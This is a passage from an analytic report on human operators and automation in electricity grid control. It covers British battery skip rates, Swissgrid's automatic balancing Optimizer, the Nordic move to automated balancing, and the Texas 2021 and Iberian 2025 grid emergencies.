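The battery skip rate was unchanged between July 2025 and July 2026, but the quantities more than doubled. Battery energy in merit rose from 138 to 374 gigawatt-hours, and the skipped part rose from 61 to 166. NESO therefore used about 208 gigawatt-hours of the in-merit energy, up from 77. Both sides can quote these figures, because NESO both used and skipped far more battery energy than before.

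Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026), which covers the summer from the battery owners' point of view, reports that NESO dispatched only 5% of in-merit battery offers, down from 12% a year earlier. According to NESO's own figures, it used 55% of in-merit battery offers in July. Modo presumably counts many offers that NESO's method leaves out.

NESO estimates that skips cost about £2.9 million a month in 2025, or 3.5% of its spending on energy balancing in the Balancing Mechanism. This is the difference between what it paid and what it would have paid by making the cheapest choice in every five-minute period. The estimate is probably too high, because the calculation treats each period separately and so ignores that a battery that discharges now may be empty later. LCP Delta's *Materiality of skip rates* (2025) reproduced the results exactly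 but did not check the underlying list of available units. The cost is small for customers, but a battery's owner loses a sale each time the battery is skipped.

### What NESO found when it looked for causes

NESO spent months investigating why skips happen, with help from the consultancy Baringa. NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* reports on 25 possible explanations, which analysts tested with more than 25 datasets and 8,000 combinations of causal models. They finished the main part of this work in April 2026. The table gives the most relevant results.

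| Possible cause | Effect | How it would lead to skips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to correct the frequency | Strong | A unit keeps power free, or runs at a higher price to be ready |
| Reserve contracts | Strong | Operators save a unit that NESO has paid to stand by, or use it ahead of cheaper ones |
| Division of the work between zones | Strong | A dear unit runs in one zone while a cheaper one waits in another |
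| The new platform and the older dispatch software | Moderate | The software's own advice departs from the price ranking |
| Errors in wind forecasts | Moderate | Operators prepare for the wrong amount of wind |
| Broken data links | Moderate | The control room cannot exchange messages with a unit |
| Keeping power free before the daily peak | Moderate | Operators hold back some units to keep their options open |
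| Individual operators' decisions | Weak | One operator departs from merit order more than another |
| Difficult conditions on the grid | Weak | Operators might turn to units they know well |

A cause is generally rated "strong" if it changes the skip rate by more than 2 percentage points or affects more than 5% of the energy skipped or taken out of merit order, and "weak" if those figures are less than 0.5 points or 1%. The analysts used judgement where the two measures gave different ratings.

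Dividing units into zones can lead NESO to skip cheaper batteries, even when the software finds the cheapest units in each zone. Suppose an operator needs 100 megawatts and asks for 60 from the battery zone and 40 from a zone of gas power stations. If the battery zone had another 40 megawatts at a lower price than the gas, NESO has skipped them. This results from how the requirement was split, which was not necessarily a mistake, and operators set the battery zone's share themselves. NESO expects system upgrades to help and plans to monitor the effect.

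The weak result for individual decisions is the most direct evidence on operators' attitudes, but it supports only limited conclusions. The analysts compared anonymised operators with one another and found that experience made little difference, although there was a moderate relationship for people with fewer shifts in the data. This kind of comparison can identify an operator who skips more than colleagues do, but not a habit they might all share, such as preferring to keep a gas power station running before the evening peak.

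Some results also changed within a few months. In January 2026 NESO rated the effect of creating extra reserve as moderate, but by April it thought the apparent link was probably spurious. Its rating for the effect of replacing the output of wind farms it had turned down rose from weak to moderate. An analysis of all the factors together was inconclusive. The effects rated strong are the most reliable, partly because they follow from known rules and contracts.

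In March 2025, skipped energy was up to 15% higher around the half-hours. Prices change then, so many batteries, cables to other countries and customers change their behaviour at once, sometimes without warning the control room. Operators then have to use whatever responds fastest and may have to reverse an instruction they have just given.

### When merit order raises the cost

Operators sometimes skip a battery to save money. On a windy day, Scotland can produce more power than the lines to England can carry. A battery there has sold its energy for delivery at six o'clock, and NESO pays the owner not to discharge it. The energy stays in the battery, so the owner sells it again for half past six, and NESO has to pay again. This can go on until the lines have room. Kirk Wilson and colleagues call this repeated selling a rational response to the prices, not malicious behaviour.

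Following merit order in these areas added an estimated £58.2 million to £97.9 million to balancing costs in 2025. All the skips in NESO's cost estimate came to £2.9 million a month, or about £35 million for the year. So NESO probably lost more by following merit order in these areas than by departing from it elsewhere.

Some operators saw the problem and skipped such batteries even when they were the cheapest choice. NESO records these decisions as skips, though its main measure leaves out most actions behind full lines. Other operators kept to merit order, and Kirk Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the inconsistency creates uncertainty for the market. NESO has proposed a common rule under which operators would turn down power stations before batteries in these areas. A consultation on this and other options closed on 26 November 2026. The rule would turn some operators' judgement into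 policy, much as CAISO's software engineers once used operators' workarounds to tune their program. Some battery owners would lose money under the rule, so they have reason to examine NESO's estimate closely.

### New jobs, published reasons and the Volta programme

NESO has changed the control room as well as its software. Since 2025, a battery dispatch engineer has been on shift around the clock. Operators have a screen that shows skips and are trained to avoid them. NESO runs a public dashboard, discusses the figures at a weekly industry meeting, and invites owners to visit the control room.

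Communication was less orderly in 2023, when one owner told ESO that ESO staff had given conflicting instructions about whether to telephone the control room after a skip. ESO asked owners to email a separate team instead, so that calls would not distract operators during dispatch.

In 2025, outside consultants reviewed the control room, partly by shadowing its staff, and made 33 recommendations. According to NESO's summary, the number of units, the volume of data and the complexity "will soon exceed un-aided human cognitive capacity". The recommendations include an audit of human factors (how well the work suits the people doing it), tighter management of unofficial software, and data standards that would let the control room use AI. The consultants also called for a review of the scheduling and dispatch roles, which had hardly changed for years.

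A separate NESO team consulted 80 control-room specialists about the next five to ten years. It proposed four new functions:

- **Data specialisation:** finding and correcting errors in the control room's data.
- **Market insight:** predicting how prices will change demand and the flows on cables to other countries.
- **Operational efficiency:** recording important decisions and the reasons for them, and feeding the lessons back to the shift.
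- **Customer coordination:** answering questions from power stations, batteries and networks.

The last two would do work that operators would otherwise do or that wouldn't get done. Recorded reasons would also help with a problem the study of causes could not solve, because the data contain operators' choices but rarely the reasons for them.

NESO has tried to fill this gap with machine learning. In an innovation project, it set out to predict how many instructions operators would give and for how much energy, and then to see which conditions most influenced the predictions. It chose this indirect method because operators give too many instructions in a shift to study individually. The project team judged language models unsuitable at that stage because they handled series of measurements poorly, though newer models may handle them better. Even an accurate prediction would not show whether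 a decision was right or what the operator was thinking.

Volta, a larger programme, would give operators AI-based dispatch advice. Ahmadi's *Volta programme* describes learned models that forecast demand, renewable output and flows to other countries, and estimate the uncertainty of each forecast. An optimiser would use these forecasts to plan generation, reserves and network limits together for the next 15 minutes to two hours. Volta began with a design by Google's Tapestry project, which also works with PJM. Under a 2025 roadmap, the first parts would run alongside the control room's existing tools during 2026, so operators could compare the advice with their own decisions before relying on it. The complete system would follow in 2027. The plans refer to "enhanced or automated" decision support, so it is unclear how much operators would still decide.

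### How much of the skipping is distrust

In 2024, leading battery developers claimed in an open letter that the control room was ignoring their batteries in favour of more expensive gas. Guest thought the operators' attitude was "if it's not reserved, it's not available". Operators can already see the gas power stations that NESO holds in reserve, so they expect those units to respond. Guest was asking only for NESO to use batteries in order of price, not for a guaranteed income.

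NESO accepts part of the complaint, acknowledging that skip rates are too high and that it used to explain too little. In *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, replies that skips have no single cause and that some are necessary to keep the grid secure. Dyke also warns that most of the easy improvements have already been made.

These positions overlap. NESO suggested that skips rose in summer 2026 because operators may have committed slower power stations early to be sure of having enough power, and kept batteries back for later. If conditions then changed and the batteries were no longer needed, they would have counted as skipped. Guest had described much the same behaviour two years earlier, but saw it as excessive caution.

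Distrust of the algorithm is the least convincing explanation, because operators have used it to dispatch large and growing amounts of battery energy, and it causes some of the skips itself. Wariness of batteries is more plausible. Mason pointed out that an operator can count on a gas power station for, say, 500 megawatts, but could not know how much energy a battery would have in a few hours. An operator who keeps the gas running for that reason does distrust the battery, but better data could remove the reason.

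Workload was probably a major reason engineers skipped batteries in 2023, when sending instructions to six of them took four minutes. It cannot explain much of the 44% skip rate for batteries in July 2026, when engineers had bulk dispatch and could send manual instructions faster. Frequency duties, reserve contracts and the division into zones account for more of what NESO can measure. Engineers' shared caution about batteries may well add to the skip rate, especially before the evening peak, but nobody has measured it separately from the effect of missing data.

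A change to the grid rules could help show whether operators skip batteries because of missing data or out of habit. Batteries had until 5 November 2026 to start declaring how much energy they can deliver or absorb, as well as how much power. If missing data made operators cautious, they should now skip batteries less often. If the skip rate stays high, habit becomes a more likely explanation. But NESO is also using the new declarations to calculate which batteries were available, and is removing some units with reserve contracts from the count. The published rate could therefore fall even if operators do nothing differently. Calculating the rate by the old method as well for a while would help show whether their behaviour had changed.

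## Swissgrid: from a tool operators ignored to automatic activation

In Great Britain, an engineer still approves each batch of instructions before it goes out. Swissgrid has dropped that step for most of its balancing energy, which its Optimizer software has activated automatically since spring 2025. Operators had hardly used the software when it only gave advice.

Nearly all the public evidence comes from Swissgrid itself. The fullest account, *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, is a company blog post by Steiner, a communications manager. Steiner quotes two people who ran the project by name, but includes only one remark from the sceptical operators, which is anonymous. *AI and data reshape the energy sector*, a report by the consultancy Detecon on an event it held in Zurich in May 2026, adds some dates and figures. Detecon doesn't name the grid company, but the tool's name and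 the dates match Swissgrid's.

### Paying early to avoid paying more

Swissgrid owns no power stations, so it buys balancing energy from other companies. Two of the products matter here, and Swissgrid's *Balancing Roadmap Switzerland 2026–2030* gives their main features:

| | Secondary energy | Tertiary energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How Swissgrid activates it | An automatic signal, every second | A separate instruction, at least 2.5 minutes before output starts to change |
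| Time to reach full power | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Usual price | Higher | Lower |

Secondary energy responds to an imbalance automatically, but operators used to decide when to activate tertiary energy. They could wait until an imbalance had lasted a while and then activate it to relieve the secondary reserve, or they could activate it before an expected imbalance. Acting in advance is usually cheaper and, according to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, keeps the secondary reserve free for critical situations.

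Activating tertiary energy early requires a good forecast. Suppose an operator expects a shortage of 200 megawatts over the next quarter-hour, which is 50 megawatt-hours. Assume invented prices of €100 per megawatt-hour for tertiary energy and €300 for secondary. Acting early then costs €5,000 and waiting costs €15,000. But if the shortage turns out to be only 100 megawatts, the operator has bought 25 megawatt-hours too many, and the secondary reserve has to remove them. If that also costs €300 per megawatt-hour, the total is €12,500, whereas waiting would have cost €7,500.

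The best amount therefore depends on how uncertain the forecast is. Each extra megawatt-hour of tertiary energy costs €100, then saves €300 if the shortage is large enough to need it or costs a further €300 if not. At these prices, buying more pays only while the chance of not needing it is below one in three. Swissgrid's real problem is harder because every provider sets its own price and the forecast changes constantly. An operator would have to solve it again for each of the 96 quarter-hours in a day.

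The Optimizer forecasts the imbalance and the market prices, works out the cheapest response, and activates the tertiary energy. Solar power makes the imbalance hard to forecast. Producers sell their output as an average for each quarter-hour, but on a clear morning solar output rises throughout that period, so solar parks produce less than they sold at the start and more at the end. Clouds add errors that are less regular. Detecon reports that the developers began with a single machine-learning model and ended with a hierarchy of more than 50, which cut the forecasting error by 37%.

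Unlike GridOptions and the British dispatch software, the Optimizer relies on learned models, and their forecasts lead directly to action on a national grid.

### A year of advice that few operators used

The idea came from several master's theses. Jacob Tran, Swissgrid's head of development, says that turning it into a working tool took much longer and depended on a new internal platform for processing data. The tool reached the control room in May 2024, and Detecon calls its introduction "turbulent".

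Operators had been activating balancing energy for decades, and Steiner reports their reaction as "why should a machine suddenly be able to do it better?" They hardly used the Optimizer, partly because it took so much time. The project team discussed the obstacles openly with them. Then Swissgrid brought interns into the control room to help, and use of the tool went up. Steiner does not explain exactly what the interns did. They may have entered the tool's suggestions into other systems or reminded operators that the suggestions were there.

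In December 2024 a performance report showed how much money the tool could save, and Detecon credits this report with changing people's minds. Steiner gives more weight to a meeting where the teams involved decided to try using the tool as much as possible. The project manager, Giulio Ferraris, recalls that the project now had management's attention and a common goal of maximizing the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, the team turned the tool from an adviser into an autopilot. The roadmap dates the autopilot from April, while Detecon and a Swissgrid job advertisement, *ML & Optimization Engineer* (2026), date it from May. The earlier date may refer to the first automatic activations and the later one to regular service.

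At the Zurich event, a speaker plotted the tool's adoption on the Kübler-Ross curve, a model of grief that runs from shock and denial to acceptance. Detecon concludes that people, not technology, were the biggest hurdle. This is unfair to the operators. The curve implies that the sceptics were wrong from the start, but the forecasting models improved a great deal along the way, and Detecon itself observes that new systems are often unstable at first. Operators may have been right to doubt the May 2024 version and still had good reason to accept the May 2025 one.

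### What the operators do now

According to Detecon, the Optimizer now carries out 98% of balancing energy activations. Operators keep an overview of the grid and, in Steiner's words, "regularly check and categorise the results". This arrangement is closed-loop control, although Swissgrid's documents describe it inconsistently. Swissgrid's *Annual Report 2025* still describes the tool as making recommendations, and the roadmap calls it a decision-support tool that runs "in autopilot mode". Swissgrid's internship advertisement, *Intern Machine Learning & Automation (80-100%)*, mentions "eliminating the need for manual interventions".

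Swissgrid (2026) said in its annual results that the system automatically activates the best product "up to a certain threshold", which is the main published limit, but gave no figure. The operator presumably decides on anything larger. If so, the remaining 2% of activations would include the largest ones, so they may matter more than their number suggests. Swissgrid has not publicly explained how an operator stops the autopilot or cancels an activation, or how often that happens.

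The autopilot has taken over one repetitive task, which the roadmap reports has freed operators for other work. That other work has grown to include frequent redispatch, which means changing power stations' output to relieve overloaded lines. In a company article about a night shift in June 2025, operator Thomas Marti says that twenty years ago the control room needed redispatch about once a year, and now it needs it several times a day (Swissgrid, 2025).

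Some of the responsibility for results has moved to the developers. The job advertisement says, "You are responsible for the performance of your algorithm", and the role includes tracking the gains and losses that the engineer's part of the system causes on the real grid. Candidates should love the speed of "vibe coding" (letting AI write much of the code) but make sure that the final details are "rock solid". The engineer will own one of several connected modules, because Swissgrid is expanding the autopilot into a family of products.

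The mention of losses implies that some activations cost more than they save, as one would expect when they rely on forecasts. Swissgrid has also discussed the tool's difficulties with companies in the market. The programme for a November 2025 meeting listed a talk by two Swissgrid staff, "Optimizer under Stress: Challenges of the Balancing Energy Autopilot" (Swissgrid, 2025). *Active Balancing Meeting* (Loser, 2026) lists the Optimizer again on the agenda for June 2026.

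### How much money it saved

Swissgrid estimates that the Optimizer saved around €20 million in 2025. That estimate depends on an assumption about what operators would have done without the tool, which Swissgrid does not state.

The total cost of balancing energy fell by 88.7 million Swiss francs, according to Swissgrid's *Financial Report 2025*, so the estimated saving accounts for only about a fifth of the drop. The report also credits lower market prices and better procurement. In a January press release, Swissgrid (2026) reported that activations of secondary energy fell by 22% between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, and attributed this only partly to the AI. The autopilot wasn't running for the first three or four months of the 2025 period, and better solar forecasts also reduced the need for all types of balancing energy.

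The Swiss electricity regulator, ElCom, had also put pressure on prices. Its *Analyse und Optimierung des Marktdesigns für die Regelleistung und -energie* reports that ElCom began watching these markets more closely in 2022, after secondary energy became more expensive following a change in how Swissgrid bought it. Companies in the market agreed to keep observing a price limit that ElCom had recommended.

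Detecon puts the cut in projected annual costs at 23%, but a saving of €20 million is closer to 10% of the 177 million francs that Swissgrid spent on balancing energy in 2025. Both figures could be right, since the autopilot ran for only part of 2025 and the projection may cover different costs. The smaller figure is the safer estimate of the savings so far.

### Why automation succeeded where advice had not

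It seems odd that operators who ignored a machine's advice let the machine act by itself. Most people would expect a grid company to earn trust with advice before automating.

Workload probably explains much of why operators ignored the tool. Without it, an operator estimates the imbalance, chooses the energy and activates it. An operator who doesn't yet trust the tool's advice still has to do all of that, and must also read the suggestion and work out why it differs from their own answer. If this takes an extra two minutes per quarter-hour, it adds more than three hours of work a day across the shifts. Advice saves effort only for operators who trust it enough to skip their own analysis, and they are unlikely to develop that trust in a tool they have no time to use. The engineer who tested ACAT made a similar complaint about the time its advice took.

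The best evidence for this explanation is that use of the tool rose when interns came to help in the control room. That would be surprising if the operators had objected only to the quality of the advice. The evidence is not conclusive, because Swissgrid was also improving the tool and talking to the operators in the same period.

Automation saves the most effort because nobody checks each decision beforehand, but that check was the reason for having a tool that only gave advice. The one-press approval that British engineers use is a compromise. It is quick and keeps a person involved, though it let some absurd prices through. Workload explains why Swissgrid's operators ignored the advice, but it doesn't explain why Swissgrid removed the approval step when it could have made approval faster.

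Frequent feedback helps explain that. Between May and December 2024, the team could compare the forecast with what had happened after each of about 20,000 quarter-hours. Within months, the Optimizer could therefore meet the standard of proof that von Meier's operators applied to new switches, even if operators weren't following its advice. A tool for rare emergencies cannot meet that standard so quickly. However, operators could not easily see the financial benefit during a shift, which may be why the December report made such a difference.

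Mistakes have fairly limited consequences. If the Optimizer activates too much tertiary energy, the secondary reserve starts to correct the surplus at once, and the threshold limits the size of the error. The activation itself is harder to undo, because a power station needs ten minutes to reach its new output and each product lasts a quarter of an hour. The correction also requires spare secondary reserve. On some summer days in 2024, imbalances were so large that Swissgrid used every secondary offer it had. A bad forecast on such a day would be more serious than the average figures suggest.

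The last explanation, pressure from management, casts doubt on the word "accepted". Once the usage rate had become a goal, a high rate no longer showed that operators trusted the tool. Automation made the rate even less informative. When the tool only gave advice, operators who disliked it could ignore it, and the usage rate fell. Now they have to intervene to have any effect, and without a published count of interventions, the 98% doesn't show whether they are content or resigned. The available evidence shows that the autopilot works well enough for Swissgrid to expand it, but an anonymous survey of the shift teams would show much better whether they trust it.

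### The Nordic changeover of March 2025

Swissgrid describes itself in a job advertisement as the first European transmission company to run such a system, though that depends on what counts as one. On 4 March 2025, a month or two before the Swiss autopilot went live, the grid companies of Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland automated the activation of a very similar kind of balancing energy. They moved from manual balancing in 60-minute periods to automated balancing in 15-minute periods, according to *Confirmation of mFRR EAM go live March 4th 2025* by Statnett, the Norwegian grid company.

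Norwegian operators were already doing by hand roughly what the Optimizer does. *Forecasting Intra-Hour Imbalances in Electric Power Systems* (2019) describes how they used this energy both to relieve faster reserves after an imbalance and to counter expected imbalances in advance. The paper proposed a forecasting tool that would capture some of their expertise and reduce their burden.

The Nordic algorithm has a narrower task than Swissgrid's. According to *Business Context*, from the Finnish company Fingrid, it selects the best combination of offers from a common list. Providers can submit offers until 45 minutes before each quarter-hour starts, and activation messages go out seven and a half minutes before the start.

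The companies first ran the algorithm in "shadow operation", in which it calculated activations while operators continued to balance the grid. Slides from an October 2024 webinar, published by Fingrid (2024), compare the algorithm's calculations with the operators' actions over about 2,500 quarter-hours, or 26 days. The algorithm would have increased production in one place while reducing it in another in 77% of the quarter-hours, whereas the operators did so in 21%. The algorithm's opposing activations were also larger, averaging 144 megawatts compared with 61 for the operators.

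The operators began with the total for the whole region, so that a surplus in Finland could cancel a shortage in Norway before anyone bought energy. The algorithm did this netting differently and responded readily to small needs. Opposing activations are sometimes justified, because the lines between two areas may be too full for their imbalances to cancel out. According to the slides, a new method of calculating cross-border capacity would leave less room for cancelling and increase activations further. But a gap of 77% to 21% suggests that the operators had an economical habit that the algorithm did not reproduce. Shadow operation revealed this before it could affect the grid, which is a good argument for such trials.

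The companies had planned to start on 3 December 2024 but postponed because the new process needed more time for "safe and effective implementation", according to eSett's *Postponement of Nordic mFRR Energy Activation Market (mFRR EAM) Go-Live*. The Swedish company, Svenska kraftnät, acknowledges in *Procurement of automatic Frequency Restoration Reserve (aFRR)* that introducing so many new procedures and IT tools at once carried "several risks for system security". To guard against these risks, the companies kept 500 megawatts of fast automatic reserve available in each direction from 3 March. MNI's *Nordic TSOs to Increase aFRR Procurement to 500MW* gives the earlier level as 200 to 400 megawatts and lists 6 and 11 March as backup dates in case of extreme weather or a major disruption.

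Swissgrid started with a tool that advised operators and automated it about a year later. The Nordic companies switched from a shadow trial to automation in four countries on the same day, so their operators never had an advisory version they could ignore. A similarly sudden changeover had caused trouble at CAISO. The extra reserve gave the Nordic grid some protection against errors, even if no operator spotted them in time.

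Volue (2025) reported that its trading customers received more than 600 activations in Denmark in the new market's first two days. That is about three per quarter-hour, which fits what the shadow trial had predicted. Volue sells trading services and software to energy companies, so it has an interest in making the new market sound demanding.

Automation's effect on costs is unclear. Statnett (2026) reported that its profit fell from 1.7 billion Norwegian kroner in 2024 to 792 million in 2025, mainly because it paid more for the services that keep the grid stable. Automation may have contributed, since more activations and a larger reserve both cost money, but Statnett did not attribute the increase to it. Other grid companies that automate therefore cannot safely assume they will save money as Swissgrid did.

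The Nordic companies are still adjusting the market. Fingrid's *Real-time publication of mFRR energy prices has started* (2025) describes a pilot that began in December 2025 and publishes prices at the moment of activation. The companies now aim to join the wider European platform in early 2027. Fingrid's *Update to the timeline for the Nordic accession to the MARI platform* (2025) explains that the European project must first assess changes the Nordic companies have requested, partly to avoid unexpected effects on the market.

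It is harder to establish how the companies prepared individual operators, or how often operators have had to go back to balancing by hand. This matters because the data exchange behind automatic balancing can fail. Fingrid's *Exceptional Nordic activation in the aFRR energy market* (2026) reports that a fault in the data exchange between the grid companies left Finland without any control signal for its fast automatic reserve for the whole of 29 March 2026. That reserve is a different product from the one the companies automated in 2025, but both depend on data passing between countries. If the newer system lost its data for a day, operators would presumably have to choose the offers themselves, which they no longer practise on every shift.

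## Emergency load shedding in Texas in 2021 and the Iberian blackout of 2025

The Swiss and Nordic systems balance a grid that is usually operating normally, so a poor decision mostly costs money. In an emergency, a grid can collapse within seconds, and grid companies have long used relays for part of the response, while people make the other decisions. In Texas in February 2021, operators had minutes to act and kept the grid running. In Spain and Portugal in April 2025, the final collapse took less than half a minute, too fast for operators to respond, and the automatic equipment could not stop it.

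### How fast the frequency falls

When a large power station fails, customers go on drawing the same amount of power. At first, the missing energy comes from the rotation of the remaining generators. They slow down, and the frequency falls with them. This formula gives the initial rate:

df/dt = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

- **df/dt** is how fast the frequency falls, in hertz per second.
- **f0** is the normal frequency, here 60 hertz.
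- **ΔP** is the power lost, in gigawatts.
- **H** is the inertia constant, in seconds. It is the time for which the generators could supply their full rated power from the energy of their rotation alone.
- **S** is the combined rated power of the connected generators, in gigawatts.

If a 70-gigawatt system with an H of 4 seconds loses 1.4 gigawatts, about the output of one large nuclear unit, its frequency starts to fall at 60 × 1.4 / (2 × 4 × 70), or 0.15 hertz per second. If nothing responds, the frequency falls from 60 to 59.3 hertz in under five seconds. In Texas, relays start to disconnect ordinary customers at 59.3 hertz.

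H × S is the energy stored in the rotating machines, 280 gigawatt-seconds in this example. In Texas it ranged from 254 to 349 during the emergency, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the joint inquiry by FERC, the US federal energy regulator, and NERC, the reliability body. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, treats 94 gigawatt-seconds as critical. At that level, the same loss would lower the frequency to 59.3 hertz in about 1.6 seconds.

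In practice, generators with spare capacity raise their output automatically, and many motors draw less power as they slow down. The formula therefore describes only the first moment after a failure.

### Relays and remedial action schemes

Under-frequency load shedding is the last automatic defence against a shortage of power. Relays in substations measure the frequency and disconnect blocks of customers when it reaches a preset value, typically within half a second. Generators have relays of their own, because running at low frequency can damage them. These were the Texan settings in 2021:

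| Frequency in hertz | Automatic response |
| --- | --- |
| 59.7 | Large customers who are paid to serve as reserve disconnect |
| 59.4 or below | Generators may disconnect after nine minutes |
| 59.3 | Relays disconnect at least 5% of demand |
| 58.9 | Relays bring the total to at least 15% |
| 58.5 | Relays bring the total to at least 25% |
| 58.4 or below | Generators may disconnect after 30 seconds |
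| 58.0 or below | Generators may disconnect after 2 seconds |
| 57.5 or below | Generators may disconnect at once |

Most of the steps that disconnect customers come before the short time limits for generators, because a generator that disconnects makes the shortage worse. A similar relay disconnects customers when the voltage is too low.

A remedial action scheme responds to a particular event without waiting for the frequency to fall. Suppose two lines carry 1,000 megawatts out of a valley full of power stations, and each line can carry 700. If one line fails, the other would have to carry all 1,000. Engineers can work this out in advance and install a scheme that disconnects 300 megawatts of generation as soon as either line fails. The scheme is fast because the analysis is already done, but it depends on that analysis being right and could do harm if the grid is in a state the engineers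 never studied.

### Texas: the nine-minute limit

On the evening of 14 February 2021, extreme cold pushed demand in ERCOT's area to a winter record of 69,871 megawatts. From about ten o'clock, power stations failed in quick succession, mostly because equipment froze. ERCOT could import at most 1,220 megawatts, so its operators had to deal with nearly all the shortage themselves.

The table shows the main steps in the early hours of 15 February.

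| Time (a.m.) | Frequency in hertz | What the operators did | Total load shedding ordered, in megawatts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12:15 | 59.958 | Called on customers who had agreed to cut their use | 0 |
| 1:07 | 59.868 | Prepared to call on large customers held as reserve | 0 |
| 1:20 | 59.944 | Ordered the first load shedding | 1,000 |
| 1:45 | 59.820 | Ordered more | 2,000 |
| 1:50 | 59.496 | Ordered more | 5,000 |
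| 1:55 | 59.306 | Ordered more | 8,500 |
| 2:00 | Rising | Ordered more | 10,500 |

At 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, which started the generators' nine-minute timers. It stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds, reaching a low of 59.304 hertz at 1:54. If it had stayed there for another 4 minutes and 37 seconds, about 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected, and all of ERCOT's area might have lost power.

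The relays would probably not have prevented this. The frequency was low enough to run down the generators' timers but just too high for the relays to disconnect the first block of customers. Only relays for 276 megawatts operated, because their settings were so close to the actual frequency. The 17,000 megawatts would have been about 28% of demand, slightly more than the 25% that the relays had to cover. In 2021 operators had to disconnect customers themselves at such frequencies, but engineers could add a relay step that does this after, say, two minutes below 59.4 hertz.

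The operators had time to order load shedding because the power stations failed one after another. Between 1:44 and 1:49, five units lost a total of 1,712 megawatts, and the frequency dropped by about 0.3 hertz. If all five had failed at once and nothing had responded, the frequency would have reached 59.3 hertz in less than three seconds, too quickly for any operator to order load shedding. This estimate comes from the formula, with 280 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy.

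The operators' orders took effect slowly. ERCOT tells the transmission companies how much load to shed, and their staff disconnect the circuits. By 1:54 the operators had ordered cuts of 5,000 megawatts, but demand was only about 2,700 megawatts lower than at 1:20.

### What the Texan operators added, and what they could not know

FERC and NERC conclude that the operators implemented the emergency measures correctly, although the first small blocks of load shedding could not keep up with the failures. With hindsight, a larger order at 1:20 would have been safer. But by 1:26, after operators had shed the first 1,000 megawatts, the frequency was back at 60 hertz, so it would have been hard at the time to justify disconnecting five times as many customers.

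The operators could also reverse their cuts, and by 2:30 they had ordered the transmission companies to reconnect 1,500 megawatts of load. A relay would have disconnected its whole block even if a smaller cut had been enough. FERC and NERC warn that a large automatic cut on top of the manual ones could have pushed frequency or local voltage too high and tripped more generators.

Operators in neighbouring regions also used their judgement. At 4:17 that morning, overloaded lines gave MISO, the grid company for much of the central United States, grounds to cut the power flowing through its network to the region north of Texas, which would also have cut Texas's imports. MISO's operators knew how serious the emergency was, so they held off for more than three hours while PJM took wind farms offline to relieve the lines.

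But the operators' knowledge was limited. ERCOT orders an amount of load to be shed, and local companies choose which circuits to disconnect. They protect hospitals and other critical customers, but a gas facility normally had to ask for that status, and most of the gas production and processing sites in the inquiry's survey did not have it. Load shedding therefore cut power to some of the facilities that supplied gas to power stations. FERC and NERC could not establish how much this added to the shortage. Relays would presumably have cut power to such facilities too, because the companies used the same incomplete lists to choose which circuits the relays would disconnect.

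Load shedding peaked at 20,000 megawatts that evening. Companies normally rotate outages so that no customer is without power for long, but they had planned for much smaller amounts. They also had to spare critical customers and keep at least 25% of demand on the automatic relays. That left few circuits to rotate, and some companies used relay circuits for manual shedding, which weakened the automatic backup. Some people had no power for up to four days. At least 210 people died during the cold spell, most from causes connected with the outages.

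Practice might have helped, but ERCOT had cancelled that winter's load-shedding drills because of the pandemic. Drills based on the existing plans would still not have rehearsed cuts this large.

### Iberia: thirty minutes of manual voltage control

Texas ran short of ordinary power, but the Iberian blackout began with high voltage. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power and raises the voltage. Generators can absorb reactive power, as can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect to lower the voltage.

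A panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies, conducted the official investigation. The panel did not assign legal responsibility. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the control room's actions. Red Eléctrica is the Spanish transmission company, so it has an interest in how people judge its operators.

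At 12:03 on 28 April 2025, power and voltage began to swing about 0.6 times a second. Such oscillations can grow until equipment disconnects, so Spanish and French operators followed a protocol their companies had already agreed. They connected more lines, reduced Spain's exports and set the direct-current link to France to carry a constant 1,000 megawatts. Voltage was dipping during the swings, so Spanish operators also disconnected some shunt reactors. When a slower oscillation began at 12:19, they connected more lines and cut exports again. They connected 11 lines during the two episodes, according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026).

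The measures stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage, because the lines carried less power. At 12:22 the operators began to reconnect reactors. They also asked a gas power station in Andalusia to start, since it could control voltage continuously. The station needed an hour and a half to start, and the blackout came at 12:33.

An earlier decision about replacing a generating unit may have mattered more. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) describes a unit in Andalusia that was due to run all day but became unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight but decided, after security assessments in the morning, that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. The panel's simulations show that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the collapse, but they do not prove that this one unit would have been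 enough.

By 12:32 the oscillations had died down and the voltage was below 420 kilovolts, within the normal range, so operators had little reason to hurry. Only about 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings. pv magazine reports that operators also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying.

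### Twenty-seven seconds

The rest happened too fast for anyone in a control room to respond. The times and quantities come mainly from ENTSO-E's briefing and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the panel's 472-page report.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| From 12:32:00 | Large solar and wind plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts, and voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts of generation |
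| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces begin to disconnect, with 928 megawatts in all |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the system collapses |

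Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further and tripped the next plant. The second trip came 19 seconds after the first, and the peninsula lost synchronism with the rest of the European grid three seconds later. An operator who recognised the problem at once might have connected a reactor or two in that time.

Several kinds of automatic equipment contributed to the collapse or failed to stop it:

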